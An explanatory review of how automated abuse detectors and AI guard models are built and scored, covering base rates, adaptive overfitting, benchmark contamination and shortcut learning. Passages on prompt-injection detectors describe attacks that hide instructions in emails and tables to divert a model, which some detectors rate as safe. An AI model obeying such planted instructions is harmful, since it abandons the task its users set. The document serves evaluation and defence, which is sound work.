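# Overfitting and Category Errors in Evaluations of Automated Abuse Detectors, and the Disclosure of Known Gaps

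## How abuse detectors work and how they are scored

An automated abuse detector is a computer system that marks content, requests or accounts as abusive. Social networks run detectors over posts, pictures and messages to find harassment, fraud and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies that offer AI models run them over users' requests and the models' replies. There is too much material to check by hand, so a detector's output largely determines what human moderators see. Developers publish scores for their detectors, most often from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of labelled examples. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations working in child safety need such scores to set a detector's threshold and decide when to bring in human reviewers. A high score can still mislead them, and understanding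 how requires knowing what each kind of detector outputs and what each score counts.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest method compares each upload with material that somebody has already identified as abusive. For this, the platform needs only a hash of each known picture, a short string of digits that a program computes from the file. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a basic version. A program shrinks the picture to eight by eight grey pixels, takes their average brightness, and writes 1 for every pixel brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their 64 digits differ, and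 a count below a chosen limit is a match. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, and Meta's PDQ use more elaborate arithmetic for the same purpose. Matching can miss a known picture if editing pushes it past the limit, and it can also match unrelated pictures. Ofcom reproduces two unrelated, unaltered photographs that share one hash. The method also cannot find new abusive pictures, because they are not yet in any database. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) still recommends it to certain services for intimate images that people share without consent.

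Classifiers can flag material that nobody has catalogued. To build one, developers collect examples, have people label them, and adjust a statistical model until its outputs agree with the labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a text classifier built at OpenAI, a language model with eight small networks in place of its last layer. Each network gives a score between 0 and 1 for one kind of content. Five cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the other three cover severe forms, such as sexual content involving minors. One message can score high on several. Image classifiers give similar scores. In a sample response from Hive, a company that sells moderation software, a picture receives 0.98 for CSAM, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for everything else. *Putting the Count Back Into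 Accountability* (2024) reports that platforms often combine hashes, which detect known pictures, with classifiers, which detect new ones.

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to label the inputs or outputs of another AI model as safe or unsafe. The first was Meta's Llama Guard in 2023, which had six categories of harm, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026). A typical prompt template, which *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reprints, contains a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on a second line. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reserves for content that is not plainly harmful but could become so in some contexts. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes two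 variants of Qwen3Guard. One labels a whole text, and the other updates its label with every token (a word or piece of a word), so that a service could stop a bad reply before it is finished. Some of the 18 guard models in the benchmark *TRACE* (2026) also produce written explanations or numerical scores. If a model outputs only a word, a developer can still get a score from the probability that the model assigned to "unsafe".

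Guard models learn a list of categories in training, although many accept an edited list. Other language models take their rules from a written policy supplied with each item. The model reasons through the policy and returns a label with its reasoning. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy instead of collecting new training data. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes their limits. When given several policies at once, the larger model got every label right on 46.3% of items. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still do better, and the models need too much time and computing power to run easily on everything on a platform. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which items a similar internal model examines.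 The internal model never processes the items these classifiers pass over, so the system misses any abuse among them.

### What happens to a flagged item

A flag can lead to anything from a blocked upload to a police investigation. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, lists blocking the content, sending it to human reviewers and intervening on the account as possible responses. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company itself involves human experts only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. It bans users who upload or request CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit organisation. The center reviews the reports and sends them on to law enforcement agencies, according to OpenAI's child safety figures for 2025. In November 2026 the company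 added a milder step for ChatGPT users who try to find abusive material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), these users see a warning, lose the conversation and cannot use ChatGPT for 24 hours. If they repeat the violation, they may have their account closed or be reported to the authorities.

Missed detections and false flags are both harmful. A missed picture stays in circulation. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* points out that a false flag for CSAM can be devastating because many people depend on the same few accounts for a large number of services.

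### Data, thresholds and scores

Developers divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test data. They fit the model to the training data and use the validation data to make choices, such as which version to keep and when to stop training. Once the detector is finished, they run it on the test data to estimate how well it will perform on new items. The estimate is sound only if the test data played no part in the training or the choices.

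Labelled examples of abuse are hard to collect. In a random sample of OpenAI's real traffic, Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.09% of cases, or about two in every 2,000. They therefore selected a mixture of messages for labelling: random ones, ones the current classifier scored highly, and ones it scored near 0.5. About 40% of this mixture was undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. This is an efficient way to build training data, but a benchmark built the same way will contain far more abuse than the traffic does.

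A detector flags an item when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. Raising the threshold produces fewer false flags but more misses. The similarity limit in hash matching involves the same trade-off. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) therefore advises services to have people check a larger share of flagged items when matching is configured to catch as much as possible.

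At a given threshold, every item falls into one of four groups: abusive and flagged (a true positive, TP), harmless but flagged (a false positive, FP), abusive but not flagged (a false negative, FN), or harmless and not flagged (a true negative, TN). The usual scores are ratios of these counts, except for the AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds.

| Score | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
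| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | The share of abusive items that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | The share of flagged items that are abusive |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | The share of harmless items that the detector flags |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | One figure that is high only when precision and recall are both high |
| AUC | The area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold | The probability that a random abusive item scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance |

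Markov and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), a measure related to the AUC. A detector that scores items at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of abuse in the data, so the same value can be poor on one dataset and impressive on another. They also warn against accuracy, the share of all items that the detector gets right. If one message in a thousand is abusive, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

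F1 ignores true negatives, so it avoids that problem but can conceal how a detector treats harmless text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models on several datasets, and four of them had F1 scores between 82.75 and 84.91 out of 100. WildGuard scored 84.83, less than a tenth of a point behind the leader, LLaDA-Guard. But on a separate set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, WildGuard correctly passed only 77% and flagged the rest. LLaDA-Guard did substantially better there, a difference that their F1 scores did not show.

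### When abuse is rare

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Its developers test it on a benchmark of 10,000 messages, half of them abusive. A platform then runs it on a million real messages, 0.1% of them abusive.

| | Benchmark | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 5,000 | 999,000 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 900 |
| False flags | 50 | 9,990 |
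| Precision | about 99% | about 8% |
| F1 | about 94% | about 15% |

The detector is the same in both columns, with the same recall and the same false positive rate. On the benchmark almost every flag is right. On the platform, moderators have to open about twelve flagged messages to find one that is abusive, and a rule that banned users automatically would ban eleven innocent people for each guilty one. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of abuse in the traffic,

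precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is small too.

Some kinds of abuse are rarer than the 0.1% assumed in the example. Markov and colleagues observed self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At those rates, the detector in the example would have a precision of about 3.5% and 1.5%, respectively. If it looked for undesired content of any kind, which made up 3.4% of their random sample, its precision would be about 76%. A detector can therefore work fairly well as a general alarm but be nearly useless for one rare and serious category, even with the same recall and false positive rate for both.

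A benchmark score is of little use without the share of abuse in the traffic where the detector will run. Recall and the false positive rate carry over from the benchmark to that traffic only if the messages are of the same kind, and precision and F1 carry over only if the share of abuse is also the same. A small benchmark also cannot measure a very low false positive rate precisely. For half of its flags to be right at 0.1% abuse, the example detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or four or five false flags among the benchmark's 5,000 harmless messages. One or two more or fewer by chance would change the estimate considerably.

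Tests on live traffic avoid part of the difficulty. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI used user uploads to compare the CSAM image classifier it released in November 2026 with its existing tool. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones, which would nearly double its precision, the share of flags that are correct. The company fal, an early user, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This figure is also a measure of precision, but it covers only one company's uploads at one threshold.

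Recall is much harder to measure this way, because the detector never flagged the missed items for review. In the example above, 100 missed messages are spread among about 989,000 unflagged ones, so a moderator reading at random would find about one in every 10,000. Ofcom suggests that services look for misses through user reports, complaints and stratified sampling (drawing separate samples from different groups of content). These methods find misses with less reading than random sampling, but user reports reveal only the abuse that somebody noticed and chose to report.

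### Two faults in the scores

Rare abuse makes a benchmark score hard to interpret even when the benchmark is sound. Overfitting and category errors affect what the score measures. For example, a stranger writes to a fourteen-year-old, "Pay me tonight or your whole class gets the photos." A detector might miss the message, flag it correctly as the sexual extortion of a child, or flag it as fraud because it demands money. If developers have overfitted the detector to a benchmark full of similarly worded threats, it will catch this one in the test but miss a rephrased version on a live service, so the published recall will be too high. If the detector flags the threat as fraud, it has made a category error. The message may then wait in a queue for payment scams while the child needs help, and a score that counts only whether the detector flagged the message will count it as a success.

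## What overfitting to a benchmark means

A developer has overfitted a detector to a benchmark when the detector scores higher on the benchmark than it would on new items collected in the same way, because of choices the developer made by looking at benchmark scores. Suppose a team tries forty versions of a scam detector on the same 500 labelled messages and publishes the best result. The published score is probably too high, even though no version trained on those messages, because part of the best version's lead comes from luck with these particular messages and will not carry over to new ones. This is usually called adaptive overfitting.

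Ordinary overfitting means fitting a detector too closely to its training data. A scam detector that memorises the phone numbers in its training messages will catch nearly all of those messages but miss scams sent from new numbers. An untouched test set exposes the problem because the detector scores far lower on it than on the training data. Overfitting to the benchmark inflates the test score itself, so the test set no longer exposes the problem.

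Contamination is the presence of test examples, or close copies, in the training data. The team might collect training messages from a public forum where victims post scams, unaware that the benchmark's messages came from the same forum. Contamination also inflates the benchmark score, but a search of the training data can find the copied messages, whereas nothing in the finished detector reveals the 39 discarded versions.

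Under distribution shift, a detector's benchmark score may be accurate for the kind of messages it was tested on, but the detector may do badly on other kinds. For example, one built and tested on English text messages may do badly on Portuguese marketplace chats.

Abusers also change their behaviour in response to a detector. Once a filter blocks "gift card", scammers write "g1ft c@rd" or ask for cryptocurrency, so a score that was accurate on the day of the test may no longer hold. This is also a distribution shift, but the detector causes it, so it can recur after every repair. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) adds that attackers can alter the proportions of different classes over time, and that a system that cannot adapt will get worse in use.

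### The parts of a drop in score

Several of these causes can act at once. Suppose a detector is right on 92% of an old test set and 80% of a new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a drop into three parts. Let *S* be the old test set and *S′* the new one, let *D* and *D′* be the populations they come from, and let *A* be the detector's accuracy. Then

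*A*(*S*) − *A*(*S′*) = [*A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*)] + [*A*(*D*) − *A*(*D′*)] + [*A*(*D′*) − *A*(*S′*)].

Recht and colleagues use error rates, which reverses the signs. The equation holds because the middle quantities cancel. If the detector's true accuracy is 89% on the old population and 81% on the new one, the 12-point drop splits into 3, 8 and 1 points.

The 3 points are the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the detector scores higher on the old test set than it would on the population that set was drawn from. The 8 points are the distribution gap, which arises because the new population is harder for this detector. The remaining point is sampling error, which comes from the random selection of examples for the new test set. Recht and colleagues call only this last term the "generalization gap", but many other papers use that name for the whole drop.

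Only the adaptivity gap should be called overfitting to the benchmark, and even that gap is partly due to chance. A detector whose developers never looked at *S* would also score a little above or below its true accuracy, but these errors would average out to zero over many test sets. Reusing *S* during development biases the score upward. Contamination also widens the adaptivity gap, and Recht and colleagues describe training directly on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity.

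A developer might also fit a detector to a benchmark's general style, for example by generating thousands of messages that resemble the benchmark's without copying any. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls such targeted optimisation "benchmaxxing". The detector may then do as well on fresh items from *D* as on the benchmark, so the adaptivity gap stays near zero and the weakness appears in the distribution gap when the style changes. The same pattern occurs when a detector relies on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in one dataset but have no lasting link to abuse.

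Recht and colleagues used the decomposition to explain the results of their own experiment. They rebuilt the test sets of two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images it is only about one point either way. The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones. Adaptivity would have produced the opposite pattern, because the newest models came after years of tuning on the same images. Each point of improvement on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The remaining explanation was the distribution gap, and the researchers could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of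 their candidate images.

A drop in performance on new data is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests contamination as a possible reason that guard models did worse on new prompts, but the drop could also have occurred because those prompts were harder or just different.

### How choosing a winner inflates its score

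Suppose a team builds 100 detectors, each of which would judge 85% of all messages correctly, and tests them on the same 500 messages. Chance alone will spread their scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

If the detectors err independently, the highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 4 points, above the true value. The winning detector appears to be 89% accurate but will score 85% on new messages. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this effect the winner's curse. Its size depends on the number of candidates and, much more strongly, on the number of test items. The table gives the average inflation in percentage points, to the nearest half point.

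| Test items | Best of 10 detectors | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Real detectors do not err independently. Developers start from the same language models and train on overlapping data, so their detectors get the same ambiguous messages wrong. If the 500 messages happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and selection can exploit only the luck that differs between detectors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. With the same correlation, the winner among the 100 detectors would gain about 2.5 points from luck instead of 4.

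Inflation can be far worse when developers use earlier scores to build later candidates. If 100 worthless detectors label the 500 messages by tossing coins, the best of them will score about 56%. But a developer could keep the labels of every detector that scored above 50%, reverse those of every detector that scored below, and take the majority vote of all 100. The vote would be right on about 64% of the test messages and about half of any others. Mania and colleagues give the general rule for *k* models and *n* test items. For models fixed in advance, the error in the scores is at most of the order of √(log *k* / *n*), while adaptive strategies like this vote can raise it to about √(*k* / *n*).

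Choosing a threshold on the test set is also a form of overfitting. Each threshold turns one model into a slightly different detector, so a developer who tries them all and reports the best F1 is selecting the best of many detectors by their test scores. Arp and colleagues call this "biased parameter selection" and treat it as a special case of data snooping, in which a developer uses information that would not be available in practice. They found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. Developers can avoid this bias by setting thresholds on separate validation data.

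Overfitting a threshold often does little harm, because nearby thresholds produce nearly identical labels. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into an AI model's input to divert it from its task. For its neural detectors, the best threshold on validation data varied between training runs, yet F1 on the test data barely changed. With only a few dozen test items, though, a handful of borderline cases can change F1 considerably.

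### How much adaptive overfitting occurs in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), the largest study of adaptive overfitting, found very little of it in 120 contests on Kaggle, where teams compete to build the best model for a dataset. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Teams see their public scores throughout the contest and their private scores only at the end. When the division is random, both parts come from the same population, so there is no distribution gap, and the difference between the scores estimates the adaptivity gap.

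Public and private scores stayed close in the four most popular contests scored by accuracy, one of which drew 35,000 submissions. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the scores typically differed by about one point or less. Of 34 accuracy contests, five had unusually large average differences, and those five had tiny test sets, data from very few people, or a split that was not properly random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that the two scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

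This is a serious objection to blaming disappointing detectors on test set reuse. Similarity between models is also not the only reason to expect such a result. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt discussed complaints on Kaggle's forums about "overfitting to the holdout". According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), they explained that the harm is usually limited because a leaderboard need only track the best score so far. It can therefore reveal much less information than a system that returns an exact score for every attempt.

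The Kaggle results are less reassuring for abuse benchmarks, which differ from Kaggle contests in several ways. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) took only 116, 132, 339, 352 and 1,000 items from five public datasets that are standard in prompt injection research. Anyone can also read the items and labels of a public benchmark and run it privately as often as they like, whereas Kaggle hides its test labels. Finally, abuse detectors can be judged by several metrics, so a developer can choose to favour recall, F1 or the false positive rate after seeing the results. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* examines how well a benchmark withstands reuse under such varied criteria.

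An experiment with smaller test sets did find a noticeable effect. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, had software try 250 model configurations on each of 64 general-purpose datasets and choose the one with the best validation score for each dataset. The validation set held 500 items for the larger datasets and a fifth of the data for the rest. On 29 two-class tasks, the chosen model's validation accuracy exceeded its accuracy on unseen data by 3.3 points on average. The search method used earlier scores to propose later configurations, and on 25 of the 29 tasks, scores were significantly more inflated for later configurations than for earlier ones. Larger validation sets reduced the inflation but did not remove the part caused by adapting to earlier scores. The method still found better models than random search,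 so some of the gains from tuning were real.

These are validation scores, which careful developers do not publish as results. But if a developer uses the public benchmark for validation, the published score could plausibly be inflated by a few points on a benchmark of several hundred items. That is enough to change the ranking of closely matched detectors. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites earlier work by Cawley and Talbot, who found that overfitting in model selection can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms. A drop of twenty or thirty points is too large to explain this way, and contamination or distribution shift is a more likely cause. A benchmark's creators could measure the effect of overfitting directly by withholding a random part of their items, as Kaggle does.

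### Test items in the training data

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of leak by the precaution that would stop each. Keeping the test set private stops only the first. The examples from abuse detection in the table are hypothetical.

| Kind | Example | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contain a benchmark message, perhaps reworded or translated | Keep the test items private |
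| Derivative | The training data contain the police report on which the benchmark's authors based a message | Control the sources of both datasets |
| Temporal | A test asks whether a shop is fraudulent, and the detector trained on later news of the fraud | Use cases still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The test messages are new but follow a template that is common in the training data | Vary the items and compare scores |
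| Acquired | A detector with web access finds the labelled benchmark during the test | Isolate the test and review its records |

Direct leakage, which is contamination in the usual, narrow sense, occurs in abuse detection. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports that the classifier's training data contained 899 of the 900 items in a public test set. The classifier had an F1 of 0.997 on that set, a result the paper attributes to memorisation and excludes. Outsiders can seldom check for such leakage. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found only two prompt-injection detectors whose developers had published enough about the training data for an audit, and its search for verbatim copies could establish only a minimum overlap.

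Finding copies of test prompts in the training data does not show how much they raised the score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper by a guard model's developers, reports that 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis-2.0 benchmark overlapped with the model's training data. Removing the 199 exact matches from the test changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and applying the strictest filter for partial matches lowered it to 0.809. The model may have judged the leaked prompts correctly even without training on them.

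*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure to test items by controlling which items each model saw. The study used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values, only one of which made the program work. Nothing in the task showed which value was right. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost the same with reworded tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points.

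Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems the models solved, but at around 100 copies that share jumped to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

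The results probably differ because of what the models had to remember. Schaeffer's models had to reproduce whole solutions, and a change of wording was enough to prevent that. Singh's models needed only one short fact, which was still correct after rewording. A detector's label is also short, so rewording a leaked abuse benchmark may not remove the advantage of having seen it. But a detector can usually work out the label from the message, which was impossible in Singh's tasks, so prior exposure may help it less.

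A guard model can also inherit leaked test items from the general language model it was built on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four such base models on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. After answering a question, some of the models wrote out other test questions that were not in their input, along with the correct answers. Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered the average scores by 1.3, 1.5, 5.0 and 16.6 points, and the top-ranked model dropped to last. This correction is deliberately severe, since a model might have solved some leaked items unaided. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), leaked mathematics problems had little or no effect on scores after initial training but gave an advantage after further training, so a base model can appear uncontaminated and still have leaked items that inflate scores later.

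### A perfect score followed by a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that looks at first like a clear case of a detector that fits its benchmark and nothing else. The researchers tested protectai-v2, a prompt-injection detector, on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them, some of which they acknowledge may reproduce publicly known attacks. The detector made no mistakes, for an F1 of 1.000. On JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts that they consider new to every detector in the comparison, its F1 was 0.000. The researchers see this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

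The two test sets contain different kinds of abuse. The JBB-Behaviors results measure recall on harmful content, but *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) notes that protectai-v2 has only two labels, SAFE and INJECTION. A plain request for help with a fraud is harmful, but it contains no instruction that diverts a model from its task, so an injection detector should let it through. On JBB-Behaviors, protectai-v2 flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones, as one would expect if it found no injections in either group. The decomposition by Recht and colleagues cannot make the results on the two test sets comparable, because it assumes that a correct answer means the same thing on both.

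The F1 of 0.000 for protectai-v2 is also not the best that any threshold could achieve, although the results table presents every F1 that way. Most of the published rates fit a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On such a set, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667, so a search that includes the lowest threshold would find an F1 of at least 0.667. The 0.000 must therefore come from a fixed threshold or an incomplete search. The AUC for protectai-v2, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.600, which is weak but above chance.

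The perfect score is also weak evidence of memorisation, because a detector that errs on one prompt in twenty would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time. To demonstrate memorisation, the researchers would have to find the test prompts in the training data or show that the detector fails on new injections of the same kind.

GuardNet's own results are a better example of overfitting to a benchmark. Its F1 on the 50 prompts was about 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. Neves and colleagues write in one place that they set the 0.65 threshold on validation data and in another that they used a separate hold-out set, but they also present 0.92 as the best result of a threshold search on the 50 prompts themselves. On JBB-Behaviors, they also searched for a threshold on the test data, and the F1 they report, 0.714, is less than 0.05 above the result of flagging everything.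 They warn that tuning a threshold on the final test set produces overly optimistic estimates.

Biswas provides more relevant evidence about protectai-v2. He set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark of direct injections, which attackers type straight into the prompt, and then tested it on instructions hidden in emails and tables. The detector rated instructions that hijack a model's behaviour, such as orders to answer in code or in another language, as safe with near certainty. These were real injections, so the detector did fail, but the form of the attack had changed, which makes the failure evidence of distribution shift.

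## How detectors learn the dataset instead of the abuse

Because abuse is rare, a team that builds a dataset has to seek out abusive messages, perhaps by searching for slurs, following accounts that other users have reported, or copying attacks from a hackers' forum. It usually gets the harmless messages elsewhere, for instance from an ordinary discussion board. The two halves of the dataset then differ in topic, authorship, vocabulary and layout as well as in abusiveness.

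Training adjusts a detector until it separates the two halves, using any cue that works. Suppose the forum's messages all begin with "Subject:" and the discussion board's never do. The detector can then label nearly all the training data correctly from that one word. Nothing in the dataset distinguishes this shortcut from a real sign of abuse.

The team then sets aside a random fifth of the messages as a test set. These come from the same forum and the same board as the training messages, so the shortcut still works and the detector scores well without recognising abuse. The failure appears only on messages from other sources, where harmless e-mails begin with "Subject:" and threats do not. It is therefore part of what Recht and colleagues call the distribution gap.

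### Topics and authors in hate speech data

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ran the same simple text classifier on six public datasets. They merged each dataset's categories into "abuse" and "no abuse", and used a list of abusive words to estimate how much of the abuse was explicit. Then they trained the classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The table names the datasets after their first authors and gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

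| Training data | Explicit share of abuse | Macro-F1 on the same dataset | Macro-F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn (Wikipedia) | 77% | 88.2 | 60 to 86 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 76% | 87.3 | 61 to 85 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 65% | 83.3 | 60 to 73 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 51% | 71.8 | 49 to 62 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 44% | 80.5 | 53 to 62 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 33% | 70.4 | 56 to 69 |

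Implicit abuse, such as a sneering stereotype with no swear words, should be harder to detect, and a classifier trained and tested on the same dataset usually scores lower when less of the abuse is explicit. The exception is Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset of about 16,000 tweets, then the most widely used in the field. The classifier scored 80.5 on it even though most of its abuse is implicit, but lost that advantage on other datasets.

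Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for terms that often accompany abuse. This returned many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and many of these were sexist. "Commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" are therefore among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in their dataset. In Founta's dataset, which began as a random sample of tweets, the top ten are all insults, slurs and swear words.

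Wiegand and colleagues trained the classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but the researchers read them and found that at most 5% were abusive. In another experiment, they deleted 25 topic words with no connection to abuse, and F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The football tweets are stronger evidence than these deletions. The deleted words helped the classifier, but it kept most of its score without them, perhaps because other words indicate the same topics.

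The three datasets that transferred best all began as random samples, to which their creators added text likely to be abusive. Training on Wikipedia comments and testing on Founta's tweets gave a score of 85.8, only 1.5 points lower than training on those tweets, so a detector can transfer well even between platforms. But the six datasets also differ in source, size and definition of abuse, so sampling may not explain all of the difference in how well they transfer.

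Authorship was another clue to the label in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can learn an author's habitual phrases even if it never sees the author's name.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reproduced the two detectors with the best published scores on this dataset and found an error in each evaluation. One team had built its word representations, the lists of numbers that stand for words in the model, from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues used only the training tweets, macro-F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1. The other team had balanced the classes by tripling every hateful tweet, but did this before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet landed in both the training and test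 sets. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and tripled only the hateful tweets in the training set, macro-F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

Arango and colleagues underestimate how much the copying could help a detector. Each hateful tweet appears three times in the data, and they calculate that with 15% of the data in the test set, 38% of hateful tweets have copies in both the training and test sets. They conclude that a detector that only recognised copies would have a recall of 38%. But recall is measured only on the test set, and most hateful tweets have no copy there. A copy in the test set has no match in the training data only if the other two copies are also in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.15², or about 2%. Recognising copies would therefore give a recall of about 98%, with no false flags.

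Correcting these two forms of contamination did not solve the problem of authorship. Among the tweets still on Twitter when Arango and colleagues collected the data, one account had written 44% of the sexist tweets and another had written 96% of the racist ones. Sexist tweets made up 20% of the dataset and racist tweets 12%. A rule that ignored the text and labelled everything from the first account sexist, everything from the second racist and all other tweets harmless would be right about 88% of the time.

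The researchers then divided the data so that no user's tweets appeared in both the training and test data. The two detectors found only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. This is a harsh test, because one user wrote nearly all the racist tweets and had to stay in the training data, so almost all the hateful tweets left to find were sexist. Even so, detectors that had learned sexism in general should have found more of them.

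Arango and colleagues also tried to correct the training data by allowing each author at most 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from another dataset. They then tested the detectors on 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition. F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 for one detector and from about 22 to 62 for the other, even though the new training set was half the size. They present this as better generalisation, but the detectors, which had previously missed most hateful tweets, now flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless ones, up from 4% and 7%. Flagging every tweet in that test would give an F1 of 59 for the hateful class. Macro-F1, which also counts the harmless class, rose only from about 47 to 52 and 54.

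### Traces in harmless examples

The harmless messages in a dataset can also mislead a detector. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) studied 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They used a program to sort the comments into 20 topics by vocabulary, then judged each topic from its most typical words. Eleven topics were specific to Wikipedia, such as citing sources, deleting pages and formatting tables. These topics contained 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

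When the researchers trained a detector only on these eleven topics, it flagged many ordinary tweets because it had learned to treat talk about Wikipedia as harmless, and tweets did not resemble that talk. When they instead removed the harmless comments on those topics from the full training set, the share of hateful tweets the detector recognised rose from 62% to 67%, of sexist tweets from 26% to 30%, and of racist tweets from 35% to 40%. The share of harmless tweets it passed also rose, from 96% to 97%, and its score on Wikipedia comments did not change.

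These gains are small, but the shortcut explains them better than the change in class balance does. In separate experiments, increasing the share of toxic comments in the training data caught more abuse but also raised more false flags, and tripling the data at a fixed balance made no difference. Removing the Wikipedia topics improved accuracy on both toxic and non-toxic comments.

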